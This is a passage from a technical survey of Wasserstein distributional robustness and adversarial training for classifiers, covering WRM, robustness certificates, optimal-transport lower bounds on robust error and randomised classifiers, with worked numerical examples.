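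Kernel methods are an intermediate case. They map each input to a long vector of features and apply a linear classifier to those features, so the boundary can be curved in the original space. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solve the robust problem exactly for a ball in the feature space. Because that ball also contains feature vectors that no input produces, the result is again an upper bound for the original inputs, once the radius is adjusted.

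When the ball is small, the worst-case loss depends more on the slope of the loss at the data than on its steepest slope anywhere. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) proves that, for a broad class of losses, the Wasserstein problem is asymptotically equivalent to training with a penalty on the norm of the gradient. In the example with one data point and logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the input has norm 0.596. For an order-2 ball of radius 0.01, the gradient penalty gives a worst-case loss of 0.1329, compared with a true value of 0.1330. For radius 0.1, it gives 0.187 compared with 0.201, because the loss gets steeper as the point moves.

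## Neural networks trained with a penalty on transport

For a deep network, strong duality leaves one hard step: for every input, the adversary has to find the point where the loss minus the transport cost is highest. Sinha and colleagues noticed that this search becomes easy if the loss is smooth in the input and the charge on transport is high enough. With the charge fixed at $1/(2\gamma)$, the worst-case value of the penalised problem for a given network is the average over $P$ of

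$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x)=\max_{v}\Big[\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\Big],$$

where the label stays fixed and the notation omits it. The maximizer, written $T(x)$, is the place to which the adversary sends the input $x$. Robust training means choosing $\theta$ to minimize the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ over the training examples.

### Climbing the penalised loss

The algorithm, which Sinha and colleagues abbreviate as WRM, draws a training example $x$ and starts a search at $v=x$. The search takes repeated steps uphill on the expression in brackets:

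$$v\ \leftarrow\ v+\eta\Big(\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)-\frac{v-x}{\gamma}\Big).$$

The first term moves $v$ toward higher loss, and the second pulls it back toward $x$ with a force proportional to the distance. After 15 such steps in the experiments, the network takes one ordinary training step, except that the gradient comes from the moved point instead of the original one:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,v).$$

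Then the algorithm draws the next example.

The training step treats $v$ as a constant, although the best $v$ depends on $\theta$. This is correct at an exact maximum because the bracket is flat in $v$ there. A small shift of $v$ changes the bracket's value only to second order, so the whole first-order change in $\varphi_\gamma$ comes from the direct effect of $\theta$ on the loss.

WRM is a particle method. In Sinha and colleagues' implementation, it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training methods.

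### When the penalty outweighs the curvature

Let $L$ be the greatest rate at which the gradient $\nabla_v\ell$ can change as the input moves. The loss then curves upward at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downward at the rate $1/\gamma$ in every direction. If

$$\gamma<\frac1L,$$

the penalty wins everywhere, and the bracket curves downward at a rate of at least $1/\gamma-L$. A function with this property is strongly concave. It has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step.

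Below the threshold, unlike in the linear case, no mass escapes to infinity and no sample needs to split. The worst-case distribution for the penalised problem is therefore the pushforward $T_\#P$, even when $P$ is an empirical distribution.

The loss $\ell(v)=\tfrac12 av^2$ on a line, with $a>0$, shows what happens near the threshold. Its curvature is $a$ everywhere. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12av^2-(v-x)^2/(2\gamma)$ to zero gives $av=(v-x)/\gamma$, so

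$$T(x)=\frac{x}{1-a\gamma},\qquad \varphi_\gamma(x)=\frac{a\,x^2}{2(1-a\gamma)}\qquad\text{for } a\gamma<1.$$

Both expressions blow up as $a\gamma$ approaches 1. For $a=1$ and $x=1$, where the original loss is 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Maximizer | Loss there | Transport penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | none | – | – | unbounded |

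At $\gamma=1$ the two squares cancel and leave $v-\tfrac12$, a straight line that rises forever.

The search also slows down before it fails. With step size $\eta=\gamma$, the update in this example is $v\leftarrow\gamma v+1$. Starting from $v=1$, fifteen steps reach 2.00 for $\gamma=0.5$, which is the maximizer to two decimals. For $\gamma=0.9$ they reach only 8.15, while the maximizer is 10. For $\gamma=1$ they reach 16, and $v$ keeps growing without bound.

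The maximizer's position also becomes very sensitive to the classifier. If training changes $a$ slightly, $T(x)$ moves $\gamma x/(1-a\gamma)^2$ times as far, a factor of 2 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 90 at $\gamma=0.9$. In general, Sinha and colleagues bound this sensitivity by a constant divided by $1/\gamma-L$, and the same quantity enters their convergence theorem. For $\gamma<1/L$ and a loss that is smooth in both arguments, the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls as the inverse square root of the number of training steps, down to a floor proportional to the error left by the inner search. This is the standard rate for nonconvex training without an adversary, but the constant grows as $\gamma$ nears $1/L$.

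The inner maximum is global, but the theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point in $\theta$, as in ordinary neural network training, and that point need not be a global minimum. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, as for linear classifiers, the method approaches the robust optimum.

### Beyond the threshold

For a network with bounded slope, cross-entropy grows at most linearly, so it does not blow up like the quadratic. Past the threshold, however, the search can stop at a point that is not the maximizer.

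For a linear classifier with weights of length 5 and the logistic loss, the curvature of the loss is at most $\tfrac14$ in the margin, so it is at most $\tfrac14\cdot25=6.25$ in the input, and the threshold is $\gamma=0.16$. At $\gamma=0.4$, moving a data point with margin 4 a distance $t$ toward the decision boundary gives the net value $\log(1+e^{5t-4})-t^2/0.8$, which has two local maxima, 0.020 at $t=0.045$ and 1.00 at $t=1.995$. Gradient ascent with small steps, starting from the data point, ends at $t=0.045$. The resulting estimate of the worst case is 50 times too small, and the network then trains on a point that has hardly moved.

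Many networks have no threshold. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$, has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Since the network's gradient can then jump too, no finite $L$ exists, and no $\gamma$ is small enough. With the loss $\max(0,v)$, the input $x=-0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the slope at the starting point is zero, so the search never moves, even though moving to 0.09 would add 0.09 to the loss for a penalty of 0.05. With a smaller $\gamma$, the search still fails, but for inputs closer to zero.

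For this reason Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $e^x-1$ for negative $x$. Its slope is continuous, so $L$ is finite. But smoothness alone does not make large perturbations tractable. A smooth network can approximate a ReLU network arbitrarily closely if its bends are sharp enough, and sharper bends increase $L$ and shrink the range of $\gamma$ with a guarantee.

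A cleverer search than gradient ascent probably could not find the worst perturbation efficiently for ReLU networks in general. Sinha and colleagues prove that there are ReLU networks for which finding the highest loss is NP-hard when each input coordinate may vary within an interval. The proof relies on 2017 work by Katz and colleagues, who encoded logical formulas in ReLU networks, so that a fast method for finding the worst perturbation would also quickly decide whether a formula can be true. The hardness result of Sinha and colleagues covers only perturbations with hard limits, although they cite it for the penalised problem too. It also concerns the hardest networks, and a particular trained network may be easier.

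Approximating the smallest change that makes an input adversarial is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows this when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the true minimum for a network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9. The stronger exponential time hypothesis also rules out some algorithms slower than polynomial time.

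### The certificate

A network that withstands the attacks tried so far may still fail against a better one. Sinha and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound on the worst-case loss itself. Let $P$ be the population distribution and $\hat P_n$ the empirical distribution of the $n$ training examples. For a bounded loss, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the training set,

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P_n}\,\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

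for all $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ at once. Apart from the last term, this is weak duality with the multiplier fixed at $1/(2\gamma)$. The last term covers the difference between the sample and the population. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and grows with the complexity of the set of networks.

The bound holds for every radius $\delta$ but is tight only at $\hat\delta$, the square root of the average squared distance that $T$ moves the training examples. At $\delta=\hat\delta$, the first two terms add up to the average loss at the moved points, which equals the worst-case loss over the ball of radius $\hat\delta$ around $\hat P_n$.

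In the quadratic example with all the mass at $x=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the point moves by 1, so $\hat\delta=1$. The bound is $\delta^2+1$ and the true worst-case loss is $\tfrac12(1+\delta)^2$, so both equal 2 at $\delta=1$. At $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 1.01 and the true value is 0.605. At $\delta=3$, they are 10 and 8.

The certificate bounds an average surrogate loss over a distribution, so it gives no guarantee for any single input. It does bound the error rate, because a wrong prediction means that the correct label has a probability of at most one half, and hence a cross-entropy of at least $\log2\approx0.69$. If the certified worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1, the error rate is at most $0.1/0.69$, or about 14%, under every distribution in the ball.

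The restriction to small perturbations comes from $\varphi_\gamma$. An upper bound needs the global maximum for each training example, and a search that stops at a lower local maximum gives a value too small to be a bound. For the data point with margin 4 above, the computed value would be 0.020 instead of 1.00. One can always choose $\gamma$ below the threshold and use a large $\delta$, but the bound rises with $\delta^2/(2\gamma)$ and soon becomes too loose to be useful. A useful certificate for a large radius needs a large $\gamma$, for which the inner search is no longer guaranteed to find the global maximum.

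The statistical term is a separate weakness. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They also offer a version for a given set of test examples with assigned labels, which needs no such term:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \max_{\|v-x_i\|\le\delta}\ell(\theta,v)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,\hat P_{\text{test}})\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\ \le\ \frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi_\gamma(\theta,x_i).$$

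The left-hand side is the average loss that an attacker can cause by moving every test input by at most $\delta$, so the certificate bounds this loss too.

### The experiments of 2017

Sinha and colleagues began with points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. They removed the points near the circle to leave a gap between the classes, with 70% of the remaining data inside. They then trained a network with two hidden layers, of four and two units, to separate the classes. WRM with $\gamma=0.25$ placed the decision boundary farther out than ordinary training or training on examples perturbed by a single gradient step. This makes sense because most of the mass that an adversary could push across the boundary is inside. The boundary was nearly a circle with ELU activations, but it remained lopsided with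 ReLU activations, which made some directions easier to attack than others.

Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELU activations on MNIST by five methods: ordinary training, WRM, and three kinds of adversarial training that limit the size of each perturbation. Those three used one gradient step, several gradient steps, or several steps with a projection back into the allowed set. To make the comparison fair, they set the limit equal to the radius $\hat\delta$ that WRM had reached. All five networks classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Under projected-gradient attacks, the four robust networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest, whether the attacks were limited by Euclidean distance or by the largest change in any pixel.

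The penalty in this experiment corresponds to $\gamma\approx1.4$. At this value, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee did not cover the other 2%. When $\gamma$ was doubled, the uncovered share rose to over 10% and the differences between the methods became less clear. In another comparison, the rival methods were trained against attacks with a limit on the largest change to any pixel. With large training budgets, WRM did better against imperceptible attacks and worse against large ones, especially when the attack used the pixel limit.

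WRM also changed the kind of errors the network makes. Sinha and colleagues perturbed single images until each network misclassified them. At the smallest perturbation that caused an error, the WRM network classified an image of an 8 as a 3. They judged this error, and its errors on other digits, reasonable to the human eye. The WRM network's gradients near the original images were also much smaller, as shown by how far the test images moved at a given penalty. The average distance differed by orders of magnitude between the training methods and was smallest for WRM.

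In a last experiment, on control rather than classification, Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to keep a pole upright on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the next state, subject to a penalty. They then compared it with an ordinary controller under the original physics and under changed physics, in episodes of at most 400 steps. With the original physics, the ordinary controller lasted 399.7 steps on average and the robust one 400.0. The averages were 150.1 and 334.0 with a pole of twice the mass, 245.2 and 400.0 with a pole half as long, and 189.8 and 398.5 with gravity five times as strong. No adversary chose these changes, and the robust controller had not trained on any of them.

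These experiments are small by later standards. The MNIST results support the claim for small perturbations, where the theory applies, but the tests with larger budgets show its limits.

### Standard adversarial training as a special case

Robust image classifiers are usually trained with a hard limit $\delta$ on the size of each perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes steps that raise the loss and projects the image back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) brought three training methods that use such a limit into the Wasserstein framework in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. The network gives class probabilities $h(x)$ to an input $x$, and $x'$ is the perturbed input.

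- PGD training adds to the ordinary cross-entropy at $x$ a multiple $\beta$ of the cross-entropy at $x'$.
- TRADES replaces the second term by $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $h(x')$ and $h(x)$. It penalises a change in the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.
- MART also uses this divergence but multiplies it by one minus the probability of the correct label, so that uncertain examples count more. It also modifies the cross-entropy term.

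The losses in TRADES and MART depend on the original and the perturbed input together, whereas the expected loss in DRO depends on one draw from $Q$. Bui and colleagues solve this by duplicating the input. Each draw from the reference distribution becomes a triple $(x,x,y)$. The adversary may move the first copy at the usual cost, and changing the second copy or the label costs infinitely much. With $g_\theta(x',x,y)$ for the combined loss and $d$ for the distance, duality gives

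$$\min_{\theta,\ \lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \max_{x'}\big[g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,d(x',x)\big]\Big\}.$$

If the cost is infinite for every move longer than $\delta$, this reduces exactly to the standard method. No point can then move farther than $\delta$, so the average distance cannot exceed $\delta$ either. The limit on the average, which is the distributional part of the constraint, therefore never binds, and the best multiplier is $\lambda=0$.

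To get a new method, Bui and colleagues soften the limit. The cost equals the distance up to $\delta$, then rises by $1/\tau$ for each further unit of distance, with $\tau$ small. They also learn the multiplier $\lambda$, which WRM keeps fixed. After each batch, $\lambda$ falls if the average cost of the perturbations is below $\delta$ and rises if it is above. The user therefore sets a radius again, and it applies to the average cost over all examples. The method does not ensure that the inner problem is concave, so gradient ascent may miss the worst case, and the evidence for robustness comes from testing against attacks.

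The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack, for the standard method and then for its distributional version. AutoAttack combines four attacks. The limits apply to the change in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | MNIST, AutoAttack, limit 0.3 | MNIST, PGD, limit 0.375 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.9 → 90.0 | 6.8 → 79.2 | 42.5 → 44.8 |
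| TRADES | 90.9 → 92.2 | 5.8 → 95.1 | 49.1 → 49.9 |
| MART | 90.6 → 92.3 | 0.9 → 92.8 | 48.2 → 49.1 |

At the limits used in training (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10), the gains are about 1 to 2 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, they range from 1.1 to 3.7 points under AutoAttack. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the gains for PGD training and TRADES shrink to 0.9 and 0.6 points. The very large differences in the middle column occur when the attack on MNIST exceeds the training limit. These accuracies were measured only with PGD, which can miss errors, so the true accuracies may be lower.

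Larger perturbations explain only part of the softened limit's gain on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, 78% of the pixel changes exceeded the nominal limit of 0.031, though none by more than 10%. Bui and colleagues therefore repeated ordinary PGD training with limits of 0.034 and 0.037. Averaged over six attack strengths, this changed accuracy by $+0.75$ and $-0.07$ points, compared with $+3.08$ for the distributional version. Bui and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the flexibility of the soft limit, which lets the search reach better local maxima. But since no change exceeded the nominal limit by more than 10%, the soft limit seems to have acted much more like a hard limit than like an adversary who moves a few inputs far and leaves the others alone.

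Bui and colleagues also tried WRM and report that it did not reach reasonable performance. This does not contradict the 2017 results of Sinha and colleagues, who claim an advantage only for much smaller perturbations. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 moves it a Euclidean distance of $0.3\cdot28=8.4$, while the average image has a Euclidean norm of 9.2.

Both groups tested their image classifiers mainly with attacks that perturb each image separately. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out that this was the general practice, even in papers that motivated their training method with a distributional threat. A $W_2$ ball, unlike a hard limit on each input, lets an attacker shift budget from one image to another, and these attacks cannot test the effect of doing so.

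## Two classes under perturbations of bounded size

An attacker who cannot shift budget from one image to another loses nothing by perturbing each image separately. The Wasserstein ball of order infinity describes this attacker. For a fixed classifier, with the labels fixed and omitted from the notation,

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_\infty(Q,P)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\ \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}\ell(x').$$

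The right-hand side is the average of the worst loss within distance $\delta$ of each point. If $P$ is the empirical distribution, this is the objective of standard adversarial training.

The two sides are equal. Any $Q$ in the ball has a coupling with $P$ that moves no mass farther than $\delta$. The loss at each end point is at most the highest loss within $\delta$ of its start point $x$, so the left-hand side cannot exceed the right. Conversely, let $T(x)$ be a point of highest loss within $\delta$ of $x$. Then $T_\#P$ lies in the ball, and its expected loss equals the right-hand side.

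Each point has its own perturbation limit, so the adversary cannot use budget left over from one point on another. Against a fixed classifier, it therefore gains nothing by splitting atoms, unlike in the linear examples of order 1.

### Measurability and attainment

The argument assumes that the worst loss near $x$ has a well-defined average. Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. In 2022 Pydi and Jog showed that for every $\delta>0$ there is a Borel set that stops being Borel when one adds all points within $\delta$ of it. If a classifier errs on exactly such a set, the attacker's probability of success is undefined in the usual framework. Pydi and Jog solve the problem by extending $P$ to a somewhat larger collection of sets, and prove that the identity then holds for every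 Borel measurable loss. The problem does not arise for continuous losses.

There may also be no point that attains the supremum. Suppose $P$ has all its mass at 0 and the loss equals $x$ for $0\le x<\delta$ and 0 elsewhere. The supremum is $\delta$, but no permitted move attains it. Pydi and Jog prove that a transport map attains the worst case if the loss is upper semicontinuous, which rules out such a drop. The 0-1 loss takes only two values, so it attains its supremum for any Borel decision region.

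The usual duality theory does not apply directly to $W_\infty$, which limits the longest move instead of an average cost. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, avoid this problem by using a transport cost that is 0 for moves of at most $\delta$ and infinite for longer moves or changes of label. Every finite budget then gives the same set of distributions. They show that this set is convex and compact, as their minimax theorem requires.

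A hard limit on perturbation size is less suited to estimation error. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, cite Bertsimas and colleagues' remark that if the population has unbounded support, no $W_\infty$ ball around a finite sample contains it. A normal population, for example, has some mass farther than $\delta$ from every training point. A $W_p$ ball with finite $p$ can still contain such a population, because a small amount of mass may move far.

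### Two normal classes

Let $N(m,1)$ be the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. Suppose inputs labelled $-1$ come from $N(-1,1)$, inputs labelled $+1$ come from $N(1,1)$, and both labels are equally likely. Without an adversary, the best classifier is the sign of $x$. Its error is $\Phi(-1)=0.159$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Now let the adversary move each input by at most $\delta=0.5$. Consider the translation that moves every input half a unit toward the other class:

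$$T(x,y)=x-0.5\,y.$$

It turns the classes into $N(-0.5,1)$ and $N(0.5,1)$. This pair of distributions and the classifier $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ form a saddle point, which we can verify by checking that neither the adversary nor the classifier can do better by changing alone.

First, hold the shifted pair fixed and let the classifier vary. The best classifier picks the label with the higher density at $x$. The ratio of the two densities is

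$$\frac{e^{-(x-0.5)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+0.5)^2/2}}=e^{x},$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when $x>0$. The sign of $x$ is therefore optimal for the shifted pair, and its error there is $\Phi(-0.5)=0.309$.

We now fix the classifier and let the adversary vary. An input labelled $+1$ can be misclassified only if it starts below 0.5, which has probability $\Phi(0.5-1)=0.309$ under $N(1,1)$. By symmetry, the same holds for the other label. So no distribution in the ball gives an error above 0.309, and the translation attains this value.

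The adversary can also cause an error of 0.309 against the sign of $x$ by moving only the inputs that this classifier gets right and that lie within 0.5 of the boundary, each by 0.5 across it. But afterwards the interval from $-0.5$ to 0 contains only inputs labelled $+1$, and the interval from 0 to 0.5 only inputs labelled $-1$. A classifier that reverses its answers on these two intervals has an error of $\Phi(-1.5)=0.067$, which is lower than the error without any attack. The selective attack therefore produces a distribution that is worst-case for the sign of $x$ but far from least favourable. The translation is least favourable because it moves whole classes, which leaves no such pattern for another classifier to exploit.

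The same saddle point works for a surrogate loss, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-ys(x)})$, where $s(x)$ is the classifier's score. For the shifted pair, the best score is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is $x$. This score increases with the input, so the adversary does the most harm by moving inputs labeled $+1$ half a unit left and inputs labeled $-1$ half a unit right, which is the translation that produced the shifted pair. Without an adversary, the best score is $2x$.

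| Score | Error without attack | Error under attack | Logistic loss without attack | Logistic loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.356 | 0.642 |
| $x$ | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.407 | 0.582 |

The two scores agree in sign everywhere, so the two classifiers make the same mistakes. Robust training lowers the worst-case logistic loss from 0.642 to 0.582 only by making the classifier less confident.

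### How the best classifier depends on the budget

In 2019 Pydi and Jog solved the two-class problem for normal distributions with any means and a common variance. In the example, the lowest robust error for $\delta<1$ is $\Phi(\delta-1)$. At $\delta=1$, the adversary can turn both classes into $N(0,1)$, and no classifier does better than guessing. For larger budgets, classifying by the sign of $x$ is worse than guessing. At $\delta=1.25$ its robust error is 0.599, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

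The boundary stays at zero for every $\delta<1$ because the classes mirror each other. With unequal variances it moves. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations 2 and 1. The best classifier assigns inputs with $|x|\ge m$ to the wide class. Pydi and Jog show that $m$ solves

$$f(m+\delta)=g(m-\delta),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the densities of the wide and the narrow class. Without an adversary $m=1.36$, and with $\delta=0.5$ it rises to 2.35. Under attack, the new boundary has an error of 0.455, while the old one has an error of 0.519 and does worse than a constant answer.

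In higher dimensions, the robust classifier may have to ignore features useful on ordinary data. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) consider classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. The adversary may add any vector from a closed, convex and symmetric set. They prove that a translation is again an optimal attack and that a linear classifier is optimal. If the features are independent with variance 1, the adversary chooses the permitted shift $z$ that minimizes $\|\mu-z\|_2$, and the lowest robust error is $\Phi(-\|\mu-z\|_2)$.

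Suppose one strong feature has mean 1, a hundred weak ones have mean 0.2, and the adversary can change each feature by at most 0.25. The adversary can cancel all the weak features and reduce the strong one to 0.75. The robust classifier therefore uses only the strong feature.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0.013 | 0.545 |
| Robust | 0.159 | 0.227 |

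In this example, robustness raises the ordinary error twelvefold. The cause is a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the norm that governs the data, which Bhagoji and colleagues describe in general terms. The weak features are very useful together because their squares add up to a large sum, but a limit on each feature lets the adversary erase them all at once.

### Pairing examples from the two classes

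The normal examples are special cases of a result that holds for any two classes. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of inputs with each label, again with equal weights. If an input from one class lies within $2\delta$ of an input from the other, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly.

To turn this into a bound, let $a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier gives the right answer everywhere within $\delta$ of $x$, and 0 otherwise. For $x$ from one class and $x'$ from the other,

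$$a(x)+a(x')\ \le\ 1+\mathbf{1}\{\|x-x'\|>2\delta\}.$$

Averaging over any coupling of $P_+$ and $P_-$ bounds the classifier's accuracy under attack. The best such bound comes from the coupling that pairs as much mass as possible at distance $2\delta$ or less. This is an optimal transport problem with a cost of 1 for pairs farther apart than $2\delta$ and 0 for all others. If $D_\delta(P_+,P_-)$ is its optimal value, then

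$$\text{lowest robust error}=\tfrac12\big[1-D_\delta(P_+,P_-)\big].$$

The averaging argument shows that the error cannot be lower than the bound. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier attains the bound if all measurable classifiers are allowed. Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof of the formula for classifiers with closed decision regions, and in 2022 they extended it to classes with unequal weights. When $\delta=0$, $D_\delta$ is the total variation distance and the formula gives the ordinary minimum error.

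For the two normal classes with $\delta=0.5$, shifting $N(-1,1)$ to the right by $2\delta=1$ gives $N(0,1)$, which shares 61.7% of its mass with $N(1,1)$. This share can be paired at zero transport cost, and the remaining 38.3% has a cost of 1 per unit of mass. The formula gives $\tfrac12(1-0.383)=0.309$, as before. The optimal map for squared distance moves every point by 2, which is more than $2\delta$, so it pairs no mass within the allowed distance and gives only the trivial bound that the error is at least 0.

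For a finite data set, the transport problem becomes a matching problem. With $n$ examples in each class, let $m$ be the largest number of disjoint pairs whose members have different labels and lie within $2\delta$ of each other. Then every classifier makes at least $m$ mistakes on the $2n$ examples under attack, and some classifier makes exactly $m$.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed this bound for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared it with the error of robustly trained networks. The gap grew with the budget and was largest for CIFAR-10. The networks may be far from optimal, but the use of a finite sample may also explain part of the gap. The lowest error on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest error on the population, because the classifier can adapt to the particular sample. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even classes that overlap can produce samples in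 which no two images with different labels are close, so that the bound is zero for the data set but positive for the population.

### When the order of play matters

The transport formula gives the value when the classifier moves first. Pydi and Jog (2022) proved that, for two classes and all measurable decision regions in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the adversary can secure the same value by moving first. A least favourable pair of distributions therefore exists, and the robust classifier is an ordinary deterministic classifier that is optimal for that pair. The next section treats such pairs around samples for Wasserstein balls of finite order.

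The equality can fail when the set of classifiers is restricted. Meunier and colleagues give an example on a line, with $\delta=1$. Half of the mass is at 0 with label $-1$, and a quarter is at each of $-1$ and $+1$ with label $+1$. Only two classifiers are available. One predicts $+1$ to the left of $-0.5$, and the other to the right of $0.5$.

The adversary can make either classifier misclassify every input by moving the outer points to 0 and the middle point to the side where the classifier answers $+1$. If the classifier instead chooses between the two rules by a coin toss for each input, it misclassifies the middle point only half the time, and the error falls from 1 to 0.75. When the adversary moves first, it can still guarantee an error of 0.75, but only by splitting the middle point's mass and sending half to each side, as in the guessing game. If it sent all of that mass to the right,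 the first rule would have an error of only 0.5.

Randomization helps in this example only because the set of classifiers is so small. Any two points with different labels lie within $2\delta$ of each other, so the transport formula gives a lowest robust error of 0.5. The deterministic classifier that always answers $-1$ attains this error.

With three classes, randomization can help even if every classifier is available. Put one class at each corner of an equilateral triangle with side 1.8, each with weight one third, and let $\delta=1$. The adversary can move any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but it cannot move all three to a common point, because the centre is at distance 1.04 from the corners. A deterministic classifier assigns only one label to each midpoint, so at most one class can be classified correctly at both of the midpoints it can reach, and the error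 is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two can overlap has an error of 1/2. The adversary can guarantee an error of 1/2 when it moves first by sending half of each class to each of the two midpoints within reach.

Meunier and colleagues prove that min-max and max-min agree for randomized classifiers if the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. This holds because randomization makes the expected loss linear in the distribution over classifiers, as it already was in $Q$, and the set of permitted $Q$ is convex and compact. An optimal distribution for the adversary always exists. An optimal randomized classifier exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that it takes the lower value at a jump. The count of mistakes generally fails the last condition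 if a score of zero counts as an error. For a finite set of classifiers, however, an optimal mixture always exists. In other cases one can only get arbitrarily close to the common value.

Meunier and colleagues prove that randomization is also unnecessary under the hard limit if the surrogate loss and the set of classifiers are convex, as they are in the minimax theorem of Shafiee and colleagues. The classifier can average two score functions instead of choosing between them at random, and by convexity its loss at any input is no higher than the expected loss of the random choice. But a classifier that is optimal for a surrogate need not have the lowest robust error. This report returns to that point when it covers the tests on image classifiers.

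Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, allowing attacks to change each pixel by at most $8/255$. The mixtures' accuracy under attack was more than one percentage point higher than that of a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result is the better of two runs, so the evidence for a gain of this size is weak.

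### Several classes as one transport problem

For more than two classes, where pairing examples is not enough, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) describes a solution by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim. It uses multimarginal optimal transport, in which a coupling joins several distributions instead of two. The adversary forms groups with at most one example per class and moves each group to a common point, so the classifier can get only one member of each group right. With a hard limit of $\delta$ on the size of each perturbation, a group is possible only if some point lies within $\delta$ of all its members. The lowest robust error is 1 minus the smallest total mass of groups that covers all the data, where a group whose members each have mass $w$ counts as $w$.

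In the triangle, the adversary forms three pairs, each of mass $1/6$. Their total mass is $1/2$, so the error is $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. If all three classes could be moved to a common point, one group of mass $1/3$ would cover all the data, and the error would be $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$.

This makes the hard limit very sensitive to small changes. Kim and Kwon place three classes of equal weight at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, measure distance by the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, and set $\delta=1$. The origin is the only point within reach of all three, and the lowest robust error is $2/3$. If the third class moves left by any amount, it can no longer meet the others, and the lowest error drops to $1/3$. The robust classifiers also fail to converge at the origin as this shift shrinks to zero. They must give the third class probability 0 there for any positive shift, but $1/3$ when there is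 no shift.

### Estimation from samples

Because of such jumps, data very close to the population can give a very different robust error. Kim and Kwon therefore replace the hard limit with a smooth transport penalty, such as $(\|x-x'\|/\delta)^p$ with $p>1$, which approaches the hard limit as $p$ grows. The classifier assigns a probability to each label, and its loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Any measurable classifier of this kind is allowed.

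Let $V(P)$ be the min-max value of this penalised problem and $\hat P_n$ the empirical distribution of $n$ independent examples. For an example $(x,y)$, let $g(x,y)$ be the lowest value, over all places $x'$ to which the adversary could move $x$, of the probability of label $y$ at $x'$ plus the transport penalty. For the robust classifier, the average of $1-g$ is $V(P)$. If the optimal $g$ is unique, the first central limit theorem of Kim and Kwon says that

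$$\sqrt n\,\big(V(\hat P_n)-\mathbb{E}\,V(\hat P_n)\big)\ \longrightarrow\ N\big(0,\ \operatorname{Var}_P(g)\big).$$

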